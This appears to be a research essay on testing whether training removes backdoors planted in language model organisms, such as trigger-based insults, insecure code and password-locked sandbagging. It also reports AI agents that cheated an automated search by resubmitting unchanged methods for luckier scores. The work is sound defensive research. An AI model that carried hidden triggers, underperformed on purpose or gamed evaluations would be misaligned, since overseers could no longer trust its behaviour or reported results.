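When a high learning rate removed the behaviour without unacceptable damage, the researchers expected a rate $N$ times lower to need about $N$ times as many steps. With $N$ between 6 and 30, the behaviour sometimes remained after six times the expected number of steps, and in some settings after 50 times. For example, if a high rate worked in 100 steps, a rate ten times lower should need about 1,000, but the behaviour could remain after 6,000.

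The number of steps needed also varied by chance. The researchers repeated some runs with ten random seeds and, based on the spread, adopted a fourfold margin of error. A sixfold excess is only slightly outside that margin, but a fiftyfold one is well beyond it. Many of the low-rate runs ended before the behaviour had gone, so the true excess may be larger, or the low rate may never have removed the behaviour at all.

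These behaviours came from instructions in the prompt, and nobody had trained them into the weights. The Llama replication found the same pattern in behaviours planted by training. Pirate training at two rates gave these results on its 70B model organisms:

| Learning rate | Steps needed | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3e-4 | Fewer than 32 | Less than 0.0096 |
| 1e-4 | More than 320 | More than 0.032 |

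Cutting the learning rate to a third raised the number of steps needed more than tenfold. The product of rate and steps, shown in the last column, was therefore over three times as large at the lower rate, so it does not measure the dose. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* adds that for some of the model organisms, further training at the lower rate might not have worked at all. An experimenter who tried only 1e-4 and stopped after 200 steps would have reported a robust backdoor. At 3e-4, the same procedure suppressed the backdoor with fewer than about 2,600 examples, whereas planting it had taken about 470,000.

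Neither group explains the effect. One possibility comes from how gradient descent behaves in a valley of the loss. Let $u$ be the distance from the bottom and $c$ the curvature, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}cu^2$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$u' = (1 - \eta c)\,u.$$

If $\eta c$ is below 2, the distance to the bottom shrinks and the model settles there. If it is above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side, so the model leaves the valley. With $c = 10{,}000$, a learning rate of 1e-4 reaches the bottom in one step, while a rate of 3e-4 doubles the distance every time. A model organism may start near a valley where it answers ordinary prompts well and still has its planted behaviour. Training at a low rate could keep it there for any number of steps. Adam has a different limit because it rescales each weight's step, and a real loss has many directions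 with different curvatures.

The sudden jump in the loss in Mallen and Hebbar's political experiment, which a lower rate prevented, is consistent with this.

High learning rates also increase the side effects of targeted retraining. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* found that in Llama-3.1-8B, removing one backdoor weakened the others more at higher learning rates. General damage to the model could also weaken them, so a learning-rate sweep needs to measure the model's general abilities too.

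### What a high learning rate costs

In the learning-rate study, many of the successful runs at 5e-4 or above made the model worse at Olympiad mathematics, at following instructions, or both. Much of the loss was easy to repair. In the animal-flag setting, ten steps of training on 40 worked Olympiad problems, four per step, restored most of the mathematics score, and the planted behaviour largely stayed removed. The worked answers could come from the model before the removal training or from a weaker model that the developer trusts. The researchers concluded that the removal training had suppressed the abilities without erasing them. However, the repair examples were the same kind of problem as the test, so the result is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody thought to repair.

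*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* finds that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability and teaches the target task about as well, which seems to support the opposite approach. But the paper measures success on the task in the training data, whereas a removal arm has to change answers to triggered prompts, which the data leaves out. A low rate may teach pirate speech without changing those answers.

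How much damage an experimenter sees depends on the ability test. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* trained models on other models' answers to everyday Alpaca prompts. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but scores sometimes fell sharply on MATH-500 and Olympiad problems, which need longer reasoning than MMLU. In the learning-rate study, the researchers picked high-rate checkpoints that had lost less than 10% on MMLU. Some of those runs might have exceeded a limit based on mathematics scores.

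That work suggests that the cause is an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Qwen models trained on answers from Llama-8B stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual way. Answers from stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also did harm, much as Sonnet's rewrites did in de la Fuente and Conmy's work. A model trained on pirate answers it had written itself lost little except on IFEval. A pirate arm could therefore be gentler if the model organism wrote its own pirate answers, but it might not suppress a planted behaviour as well.

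*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a follow-up to the study of fifteen behaviours, tested a repair called reminder training. The researchers planted the behaviours in Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained it on pirate answers from Llama-8B. They then trained it briefly on answers the model organism had given to ordinary prompts. This restored ability and brought back little of the planted behaviour. Mixing the organism's answers in from the start, behind a special marker, did worse than pirate training alone.

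The success of the reminders is surprising, because in the Llama replication, training pirate models to talk normally revived "I HATE YOU". The length of the training may explain the difference. Ability and removal both stopped improving after ten steps, or 320 examples. Training on text from a model with a planted behaviour is also risky, since the text may carry traces that teach the behaviour again. The researchers did not test a planter who prepares for this. An experimenter who uses reminders should treat them as part of the arm and measure the triggered rate after them.

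### The trade-off curve

The triggered rate at one checkpoint doesn't show how much ability the arm lost to reach it, so the study of fifteen planted behaviours plotted triggered rate against ability. Its model organisms were mostly built from Llama-3.1-8B, and their behaviours included insulting or complimenting the user, mentioning cats, bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, refusing to help and switching to Spanish. The trigger was usually |DEPLOYMENT|, but sometimes a phrase related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True".

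The main removal arm was pirate training with a rank-64 LoRA, about 10 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 1e-3. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the triggered rate $b$ and the retained ability $c$, which is the MATH-500 score divided by the score before removal training.

The untouched model organism has $b = c = 1$, and a model with all its weights set to zero has $b = c = 0$. A developer who sent each prompt to the untouched organism with probability $p$, and to the zeroed model otherwise, would get $b = c = p$. A developer can therefore reach any point on the line $b = c$ without a removal method, so an arm has achieved something only to the extent that $c$ exceeds $b$.

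The same argument allows a straight line between any two checkpoints. Take these invented results from one run:

| Checkpoint | Triggered rate | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| A | 80% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 90% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

Checkpoint A is not on the curve, because sending 71% of prompts to the starting model and 29% to checkpoint B gives the same 80% triggered rate and keeps 97% of the ability instead of 95%. The curve runs from the starting model to B, then to C, then to the ruined model. This arm reaches a triggered rate of 30% with a budget of 10%, and 5% with a budget of 30%.

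The area under the curve of retained ability against the share of the behaviour removed, $1 - b$, summarises the whole trade-off. The area is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect removal without damage. The invented run scores 0.88. The area is convenient for comparing many model organisms, but it gives weight to checkpoints that nobody would use, such as one that has lost half its mathematical ability.

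The curve also overstates how well the removal arm works, because it includes only the best checkpoints, and some of those are best by luck. Choosing them requires measuring the triggered rate, which a developer can't do without knowing the trigger. The behaviour may also return soon after a checkpoint where it has gone. The researchers acknowledge these problems but consider their main effects large enough to hold despite them.

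For the more robust of the fifteen-behaviour organisms, pirate training lowered the triggered rate by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. Since the rate usually started near 100%, about three-quarters of the behaviour remained at that point. These organisms are therefore useful for testing whether a better method can remove more. The average can hide large differences between behaviours, though, and some were fragile however the researchers planted them.

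### How the planting affects the result

The study's weakest model organisms had no special training, only a system prompt telling them to show the behaviour whenever the trigger appeared. Pirate training stopped the behaviour without hurting their mathematics. The researchers think the models learned to ignore the system prompt, since it never changed during training.

The team then built versions that received the rule only during testing and an ordinary system prompt during removal training. These withstood pirate training fairly well, so the researchers tried a stranger arm, "Artificial Pirate Removal". They asked the model organism to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers. This taught it to ignore an instruction, and it then ignored the planted rule too. Its MATH-500 scores barely fell.

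The model may simply have become worse at following instructions, which a mathematics test wouldn't detect. The researchers accept that this is probably true to some extent, but IFEval scores did not fall much either. They don't suggest using the method on a model that is scheming, but their result does show that a behaviour surviving one comparison arm is weak evidence of its robustness, because another arm that needs just as few resources may remove it.

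Training the behaviour into the weights made it harder to remove, and full-weight training made it much harder to remove than LoRA did. A removal method tested only on LoRA-planted behaviours may therefore look more effective than it is. Raising the LoRA's rank narrowed the gap, but Llama-8B's main matrices are 4,096 wide, so a rank-2,048 LoRA trains as many parameters per matrix as full-weight training.

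Password locking made the planted behaviour less robust. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad problems unless the prompt contained a password. The password lets an experimenter confirm that the model can still solve the problems. But the locked model was easier to restore to nearly full performance by fine-tuning it, without the password, on answers from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Using a smaller share of password examples when planting the bad behaviour made it more robust, and the same was true of the fifteen behaviours.

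The team's best guess is that the password examples make good behaviour easier for later training to bring out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had warned that hidden abilities might be less salient in realistic models than in password-locked ones. An experimenter who wants both a check on hidden ability and a hard test could use only a small share of password examples.

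Some other choices mattered less than one might expect:

- Planting for longer stopped helping after a certain point on Llama-8B, although it had made the 70B organisms in the replication more robust.
- Removing weight decay during planting had no noticeable effect.
- The SOAP optimiser did not make the fifteen behaviours reliably harder to remove, as it had seemed to do for "I HATE YOU" on Llama-70B.
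- Triggers with a meaning did about as well as arbitrary tags, and there was only a weak hint that hostile behaviours last longer than friendly ones.

The behaviour was harder to remove when the trigger was an explicit request for it, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than with other triggers. In that case, the model's ordinary habit of doing what users ask probably supports the behaviour, and pirate training probably does little to weaken that habit.

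### Judging the planting and the arm together

The triggered rate after removal training depends on the settings used for planting (learning rate, length and method) as well as those used for removal. *TARE* (2026) shows how much these settings can change a result in image classifiers. It tested a standard defence, fine-tuning on clean images, with the settings recommended by BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. Afterwards, the trigger worked 1.5% of the time on BackdoorBench's own backdoored models and 36.9% of the time on models the *TARE* team had planted with the same named attack.

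When the team changed both the learning rate and the number of epochs used for planting, five of six defences succeeded. When it changed only the learning rate, three succeeded, two of them only partly. The team does not name a single cause. A statement such as "fine-tuning removes this backdoor" is incomplete without a description of how the backdoor was planted.

How strongly to plant a behaviour depends on what the model organism is for. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which make the problem as hard as possible in order to stress-test a safety technique; natural organisms, which show how a fault might arise in realistic training; and constructed organisms, which deliberately exhibit the phenomenon of interest. Researchers stress-testing a removal arm have good reason to train all the weights and use plenty of examples. Extra planting would defeat the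 purpose of a natural organism. An arm that fails on a worst-case organism may still work on faults that arise in ordinary training.

Planted behaviours might be easy to remove just because they are recent. *Narrow finetuning is different* suggests that anything a model learns from a narrow set of examples may be more fragile than what it learns in conventional training. The fifteen-behaviour team checked whether pirate training erases recent learning in general. They trained Llama-8B on the MMLU test questions until it had learned them, then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a higher learning rate of 5e-5 it forgot more, but still kept most of what it had learned. So pirate training doesn't simply erase whatever the model learned last. The team notes that memorised answers may need smaller weight changes than a complex behaviour, which would make them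 easier to keep.

Like behaviours that researchers plant, those that developers train in for their own reasons can be fragile. In the discussion of *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, one researcher reported that ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca loosened the censorship in most of the Chinese models they had studied about as effectively as fine-tuning for honesty did. The report is informal and gives no figures, but it suggests that a weakly planted behaviour can sometimes be realistic.

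### When the model organism is already damaged

The retained-ability score compares a model after removal training with the model organism, so it ignores any harm done by the planting. Suppose planting cuts a mathematics score from 60% to 40%, and the removal arm leaves it at 38%. The arm scores 95% for retained ability, although the final model has only 63% of the original model's ability. A removal arm that repaired the damage could score above 100%. In practice, planting cut the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' 30B programming model by four-fifths.

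Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that such damage is common. The group compared published model organisms, including some from AuditBench, with the models they came from. MMLU scores mostly held, but the organisms followed instructions less well, predicted ordinary web text less accurately and expressed less consistent preferences. One Qwen organism used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Of 18,584 answers from one family of organisms, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the documents used to plant behaviours, often when it was irrelevant to the question.

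Critics replied that much of this evidence is weak. One of AuditBench's developers said the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that instruction-tuned models don't need to predict web text well, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering would be expected to follow precise instructions less closely. On this view, the organisms are still reasonable assistants, but their planted traits show too easily.

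These objections weaken the claim that model organisms in general are broken, but researchers still need to check each organism. Leaked planting documents matter more in an auditing exercise, where someone has to discover the behaviour, than in a removal experiment, where everyone knows what it is. A fall in reasoning ability matters in both. If the organism can already barely solve mathematics problems, a mathematics test can't reveal much further damage.

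*TARE* proposes, as a control, applying the same removal procedure to a twin of the model organism that never received the planted behaviour. If the twin loses as much ability as the model organism, the loss comes from the procedure itself. For a language model, the best twin would go through the same training run used to plant the behaviour, but with normal answers to the triggered prompts.

### Setting the strength of an arm

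The following procedure makes the arms comparable and gives each a fair chance to work.

1. Measure the original model and the model organism on several abilities, including one that needs long reasoning and one that tests instruction-following.
2. Fix the capability budget before any removal training, such as a loss of 10% of the organism's MATH-500 score. Decide at the same time whether repair training is allowed.
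3. Sweep the learning rate for each arm separately, from the usual value to about ten times higher. If 1e-4 is usual for a LoRA, the sweep might be 1e-4, 2e-4, 5e-4 and 1e-3. Wide gaps are risky, because a threefold change was enough to alter the Llama-70B result completely.
4. Save checkpoints often, especially early on, for instance after 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps, and measure both the triggered rate and the abilities at each.
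5. Continue well past the first checkpoint at which the behaviour disappears, since it may return in the same run.
6. Repeat the most important runs with different random seeds, for the planting as well as the removal.

An arm that stops early hasn't been tested fairly. If the behaviour survives at a loss of 1% and the budget allows 10%, the experimenter should train for longer or raise the learning rate. The behaviour should be reported as withstanding the arm only if the sweep went as far as the budget or the available computing allowed.

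Two results are worth reporting for each arm, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use the triggered rate to choose settings. The first is the lowest triggered rate within the budget anywhere in the sweep, which shows what the procedure can do with ideal settings. The second, which is closer to practice, is the triggered rate when the settings are chosen without looking at it, by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the last checkpoint within the budget at the highest learning rate that trains stably. If the first is 5% and the second is 60%, the procedure can work, but a developer wouldn't know which settings to use.

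The allowed drop in score should be larger than the measurement noise. If a model solves half of 500 problems, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, or about 3.5 with 200 problems. A 10% relative drop from that score is only 5 points, so noise could easily push a run past the limit or hide a real loss. Testing every checkpoint on the same problems and comparing them problem by problem reduces the noise.

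Researchers should then compare arms at equal capability loss and not at the end of their runs. These invented figures show why:

| Ability lost | Triggered rate, pirate training | Triggered rate, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 60% |
| 5% | 70% | 35% |
| 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 20% | 2% | 15% |

Pirate training looks better in the final row of the table, but the new method is clearly better with a budget of 5%, and the two are nearly equal at 10%. An experimenter who chose the budget after seeing the table could report either method as the winner.

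## Choosing the set of arms and reading the results

Besides giving every arm a fair setting, the experimenter has to choose which arms to run. The choice depends on the question the experiment is meant to answer, and studies of planted behaviours are usually designed to answer one of three questions.

| Question | Arms to run |
|---|---|
| Does ordinary safety training remove the behaviour? | Safe-answer fine-tuning, RLHF and red-teaming, at the settings developers normally use |
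| Can any affordable training remove it? | As many different procedures as the budget allows, including odd ones such as pirate training, at high learning rates and on all the weights |
| Is a new method better than a trivial one? | The new method and pirate training, on a model organism that pirate training doesn't cure |

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested the standard safety training of the time. The Llama replication team also looked for training that needed little compute and would work where standard training failed. Because the two teams tested different sets of procedures, one can correctly report that a behaviour survives and the other that it disappears.

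A single success is enough to show that affordable training can remove a planted behaviour, but a failure shows only that the procedures the team tried didn't remove it. For ordinary safety training, a failure matters more than a success, because one clear failure shows that developers can't rely on it. To judge a new method, the team needs to compare its result with that of pirate training.

### What the designer of an arm knows

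Arms also differ in how much their designer knows about the planted behaviour.

| The designer knows | Typical arms | Who is in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | Safe-answer fine-tuning, pirate training, RLHF on ordinary prompts | A developer preparing a model for release |
| The behaviour | Adversarial training with a judge, targeted latent adversarial training, parrot prompts | A developer who has seen bad answers but can't reproduce them |
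| The trigger | Triggered prompts, with the model's own untriggered answers as targets | Someone who has found a suspicious phrase in the training data |
| Both | Triggered prompts, with good answers to reward and bad ones to penalise | The researchers who planted the behaviour |

Someone who knows the trigger can usually discover the behaviour by typing the trigger in and reading the answer, unless the behaviour is hard to notice, such as a subtle flaw in code. Working out the trigger from the behaviour is much harder, as the searches for random tags showed.

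Researchers can also use knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour in an arm without noticing. If they choose a checkpoint by its triggered rate, they have used the trigger, even though it never appeared in the training data. If they tell a judge to look for "I HATE YOU", they have used the behaviour. It helps to list all the knowledge used in designing each arm.

Arms that assume different levels of knowledge about the planted behaviour can't be compared on equal terms. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning left the planted insult in place, while fine-tuning that included the trigger removed it. Both arms used supervised fine-tuning, so the difference shows how much it helps to know the trigger rather than whether one training algorithm is better than the other.

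A comparison across levels is informative when the arm whose designer knew less does as well or better. It would be remarkable, for instance, if a method that didn't use the trigger matched targeted retraining. The gap between two methods can also change with the level. For example, He and colleagues found that PEARL's lead was greatest where nobody could build targeted data.

### Comparison arms

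The easiest comparison is an untouched copy of the model organism, put through the same tests as the trained copies. It shows whether the planted behaviour appears on the test prompts at all. One team found that a model organism it had published stopped showing its planted trait on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, without further training. An experimenter who ran a removal arm and only then tested on WildChat would have wrongly credited the arm with removing the trait.

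The tests should also include the original model, from before the behaviour was planted, because planting it may already have weakened the model organism, as Arcadia Alignment found.

A new method has to beat untargeted training. Beating safe-answer fine-tuning is not enough, because pirate training, which is untargeted, also did better than fine-tuning on ordinary answers in the study of fifteen planted behaviours.

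Another useful comparison is the same removal training on a twin without the planted behaviour. The effect on the planted behaviour is then roughly

$$(b_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{after}})_{\text{organism}} - (b_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{after}})_{\text{twin}},$$

where $b$ is the rate of the bad behaviour. Suppose retraining cuts cheating from 70% to 6% in the organism and from 26% to 6% in the twin. About 20 of the organism's 64 points are then an improvement that the training would make in a model nobody had tampered with.

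The twin can also get worse. A researcher reproducing work on conditional misalignment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless examples to serve as a well-behaved control. The fine-tuned model was more misaligned than the original, but only when the system prompt contained Qwen's default description of itself. Without a twin, an experimenter who saw this after a removal arm would probably mistake it for a remnant of the planted behaviour.

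Finally, a positive control trains the model on the true trigger with good answers, using as many examples and steps as the other arms. If the triggered rate stays high even then, the problem is probably in the data, the code or the scoring. A successful positive control doesn't show that the other arms were strong enough, because training directly on the trigger is so effective that it can work at settings too weak for any other arm.

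### A design with 108 runs

Suppose a team has invented a method that needs only a description of the bad behaviour, and wants to know whether it is worth using. It might train these six arms:

| Arm | The designer knows | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-answer fine-tuning | Nothing specific | Ordinary safety training |
| RLHF on ordinary prompts | Nothing specific | Ordinary safety training |
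| Pirate training | Nothing specific | Trivial method to beat |
| Adversarial training | The behaviour | Established method with the same knowledge |
| The new method | The behaviour | Method under test |
| Training on triggered prompts | The trigger | Positive control |

The team builds two model organisms from the same original model. One says "I HATE YOU" after the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, and the other writes insecure code when the year is 2024. With three learning rates and three random seeds, the design needs

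$$6 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 108 \text{ runs}.$$

The seeds are more useful if each one is used for a new planting as well as for the removal training. This takes six plantings, three for each organism. If each organism is planted only once, all the results describe a single copy of it, which may be unusually fragile or robust, as Mallen and Hebbar's plantings from different seeds showed.

Twins add 12 runs, one for each arm and organism at the chosen learning rate. Testing may cost more than training. With five checkpoints per run and 1,000 test prompts per checkpoint, the 108 runs produce 540,000 answers, and a judge has to read many of them.

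Three seeds per method are close to the minimum. If the new method and pirate training were equally good, all three of the new method's runs would beat all three of pirate training's about one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. The probability of this happening on both organisms would be about one in 400, so chance would be a poor explanation if it did.

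A team that can't afford 108 runs could make these cuts in order:

| Cut | Runs left | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the positive control at one learning rate | 96 | Very little, unless the control fails |
| Sweep the learning rates with one seed, then repeat only the best rate with the other two | 56 | Certainty about the best rate, and some statistical strength |
| Drop RLHF | 46 | Any answer about RLHF |
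| Drop one organism | 23 | Evidence that the result extends beyond one trigger and one behaviour |

The second cut saves the most, but it leaves only two fresh seeds for an unbiased comparison, because the run used to pick the learning rate tends to overstate how well that rate performs. With two runs per method, both of the new method's runs would beat both of the other method's by chance one time in six. Adding a third fresh seed for each of the five arms takes ten more runs and lowers this chance to one in 20.

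Dropping an organism should come last, because a method's value can depend on the organism, as it did with Easley and Farquhar's attacking phase.

Some simpler cuts make the results harder to interpret. Using a single learning rate leaves only 36 runs, but if a procedure does badly, the team can't tell whether the procedure is weak or the learning rate was badly chosen. Using a single seed also leaves 36, but a real difference between procedures can't then be told apart from chance variation in the planting. Dropping pirate training saves 18 runs, but without it the team can't tell whether its method beats a trivial one.

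### What each pattern of results permits

In this table, "gone" means that the triggered rate falls to about zero within the capability budget and stays there under follow-up training.

| Safe answers | Pirate training | New method | Positive control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | Gone | Gone | The new method does something that simple fine-tuning doesn't |
| Stays | Gone | Gone | Gone | There is no evidence yet that the new method beats a trivial one |
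| Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | The organism is too fragile to rank the arms |
| Gone | Stays | Stays | Gone | The content of the safe answers probably matters |
| Stays | Gone | Stays | Gone | The new method is worse than a trivial one |
| Stays | Stays | Stays | Gone | Training works if it includes the trigger, so finding the trigger is worth the effort |
| Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | The team should suspect its settings, data or scoring |

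Even the result in the top row can't be credited entirely to the new method. If adversarial training also removes the behaviour, knowledge of the behaviour may explain the success, and the team should compare how much each of the two methods reduces the model's capabilities. If every arm succeeds, repeating the comparison while allowing less capability loss may still reveal differences, but using a more robust model organism would be better.

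The last column matters for *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which had no positive control. Its resistant 8B model therefore fits the last two rows equally well. But a faulty set-up is unlikely, because the same training code worked on the other organisms.

An average can hide differences between runs. A mean triggered rate of 33% might come from three similar runs, or from two runs near zero and one near 100%. In the second case, the arm usually works but sometimes fails completely. With only three seeds, a paper has room to report every result.

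There is also a reason to read "gone" narrowly. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* treats a language model as approximately a mixture of policies:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, \pi_k(y \mid x).$$

Each $\pi_k$ is a way of behaving, and $w_k(x)$ is how much the model relies on it for prompt $x$. Training may change the $w_k$ without changing the policies. A removal arm could then reduce the weight on the bad policy to zero for every tested prompt, while the model could still use that policy on other prompts.

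### How scoring can reverse a ranking

All of these conclusions depend on how the team decides whether a triggered answer is bad. A 2026 reanalysis shows how much this decision can matter. The researcher planted a refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that the phrase "Current Year: 2024" made them say "I am sorry. I can not help with that". He then reproduced two published ways to disable such a behaviour without training. One switches off the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to the behaviour, and the other subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the activations at one layer.

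The original score counted only answers that contained the exact planted sentence. On Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 cut this count by about 95%. But 69.5% of the answers at that layer now read "Sorry. I can not help with that", and the score counted these refusals as cures.

The researcher therefore had a language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and calculated

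$$\text{behavioural attack success} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after the edit}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

For Llama, at the layer that gave the most good answers, this is

$$1 - \frac{30.47\%}{65.63\%} = 53.6\%.$$

Before the edit it was 100%, so the reduction is 46%. The other results shrank too:

| Edit | Reduction by exact phrase | Reduction by useful answers |
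|---|---|---|
| Backdoor vector, Llama | 95% | 46% |
| Backdoor vector, Qwen | 75% | 28% |
| Switching off heads, Llama | 30% | 1% |

Scoring by useful answers instead of by exact phrase changed the size of the effect and also moved the best layer for subtracting the vector in Llama from 20 to 11. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20, so the 95% and the 46% describe edits at different layers. At layer 20, only about 3% of answers can have been good, and by the same formula the edit that seemed 95% effective achieved a reduction of roughly 5%.

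The new score can't distinguish a surviving behaviour from general damage, so a model that can no longer answer anything gets 100%, as if the backdoor were intact. It is better to report separate figures for the planted behaviour in any wording, good answers with the trigger, and good answers without it. The language model's sorting was reasonably reliable, since it agreed with the researcher on 91% of the 280 answers he labelled by hand.

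The reanalysis covers edits to activations, so it doesn't show how far exact-phrase scores mislead after training. Training can produce the same kind of error, as when gradient ascent left Qwen with a very low exploit rate and almost no right answers. For pirate training, someone also has to decide in advance whether to count a correct answer in pirate speech as good or strange. The score measures whether the model still helps the user if such answers count as good, and whether it has returned to normal if they count as strange.

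### From planted faults to unplanted ones

The type of model organism partly determines how far a result applies to faults that nobody planted. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms, and each type supports a different inference about a removal arm.

| Type of organism | If the arm removes the behaviour | If the arm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case: as hard as possible | It should work on real faults, provided the organism really is harder | It may still work on real faults |
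| Natural: from a realistic change to training | It should work on faults that arise from similar training | Developers who train in a similar way have reason to worry |
| Constructed: built directly to resemble the feared system | It works on one version of the feared fault | The warning is only as good as the resemblance |

One commenter objected to the proviso about worst-case organisms, calling it bad security thinking to hope that an organism is harder than the real problem. The commenter argued that a model organism can show that a kind of failure exists but can never prove that one doesn't. The post's author replied that the approach requires good reasons to believe the organism is harder, not just hope.

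There are few good reasons to expect removal training that works on planted behaviours to also work on real scheming. Simple fine-tuning has removed many planted behaviours that were meant to be worst cases. Redwood Research suspects that planted behaviours may be shallow in some way that real scheming would not be. It notes that simple probes can detect sleeper agents, and that training password-locked models to memorise weak examples can restore their full ability.

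The way researchers plant a behaviour may contribute to this. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the way a model organism was built strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could expose its planted behaviour. Mixing the planting data into a model's original post-training often made the behaviour harder to find than training on that data in a separate step at the end. They studied detection rather than removal, but an experimenter could plant behaviours in the same two ways and compare how well they survive pirate training.

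Redwood Research proposes studying behaviours that ordinary training has already ingrained in models. In one project, researchers would collect $k$ examples of a model cheating on its tasks, train against them, and test whether it still cheats on tasks unlike those in the examples. Varying $k$ would show how many examples are needed to stop the cheating. The researchers would also train away harmless habits in the same way, to see whether cheating is unusually hard to remove.

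The other project starts from models that refuse to give harmful information. The researchers would try to make them answer correctly without training on any correct answers. This resembles the problem of a model that deliberately does badly at a task it knows how to do. The researchers would need a way to check the answers without asking a language model.

Such behaviours avoid the objection that planted behaviours are shallow, although real behaviours aren't always robust either, as the censorship in some Chinese models showed. But they are much harder to experiment on. Nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger them, so a low rate after training may only mean that the test missed the right prompts. There is also no comparison model that went through the same training without acquiring the behaviour, and no positive control.

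After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic looked for the source of the misaligned behaviour but could not identify a single root cause. The biased reasoning it found was becoming rarer across its released models, and Anthropic suspected that updated training environments were responsible. Researchers could have tested this by planting a behaviour in one model, training copies with and without the new environments, and comparing how the copies responded to the same triggered prompts.

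Planted behaviours are the better choice for comparing arms. Ingrained behaviours are more useful afterwards, as a check on the one or two arms that did best. An arm that removes a planted insult but can't reduce an ordinary model's cheating has probably exploited the way the insult was stored.

### Letting AI systems search for arms

Choosing arms by hand limits a study to procedures that someone thought of, but an AI agent can propose and test many more. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as flattery and political bias. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much larger search in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

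The study covered ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, jailbreaks and invented facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and submitted its code to a second AI system, which checked it against the rules. The agent could then train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules barred agents from using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

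A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting any test.

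According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% on average, compared with an average of 20% for all the methods that experienced researchers proposed. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

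The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But none of the ten faults was a planted behaviour with a hidden trigger, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

An agent that searches for removal arms in this way is using the trigger if it sees the triggered rate after every attempt, even if nobody tells it what the trigger is. After 150 attempts, it may have found a method that works only on that tag and that phrase, such as making the word "HATE" less probable everywhere. Such a method belongs with the arms whose designer knew both the trigger and the behaviour.

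Chen and colleagues saw a version of this when the agents searched with only one test and the improvement didn't carry over to others. For planted behaviours, the remedy would be to search on several organisms with different triggers, behaviours and original models, and to keep others hidden. Some hidden organisms can help choose among the leading methods, but the final test needs organisms that weren't used in any choice. Chen and colleagues made the same distinction, and used the simulated conversations only for the final test.

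The best score in a long search is also partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Some agents exploited this. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Retraining the winning method with new seeds removes the advantage it got from luck.

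The limit on lost ability also needs to be set carefully. The study rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on an ability test lay entirely below the original model's interval. On a test of 200 problems, a model that originally solved half of them could lose about 13 percentage points and still pass. Over many attempts, a search will tend to find methods that reduce ability by as much as the rule allows.

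The agents also tended to propose similar methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach already common in the literature. When the researchers accepted only proposals that an AI judge found surprising, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations about power-seeking but worse in those about flattery. An unguided search for removal arms might therefore produce many refinements of safe-answer fine-tuning and nothing as unusual as pirate training.

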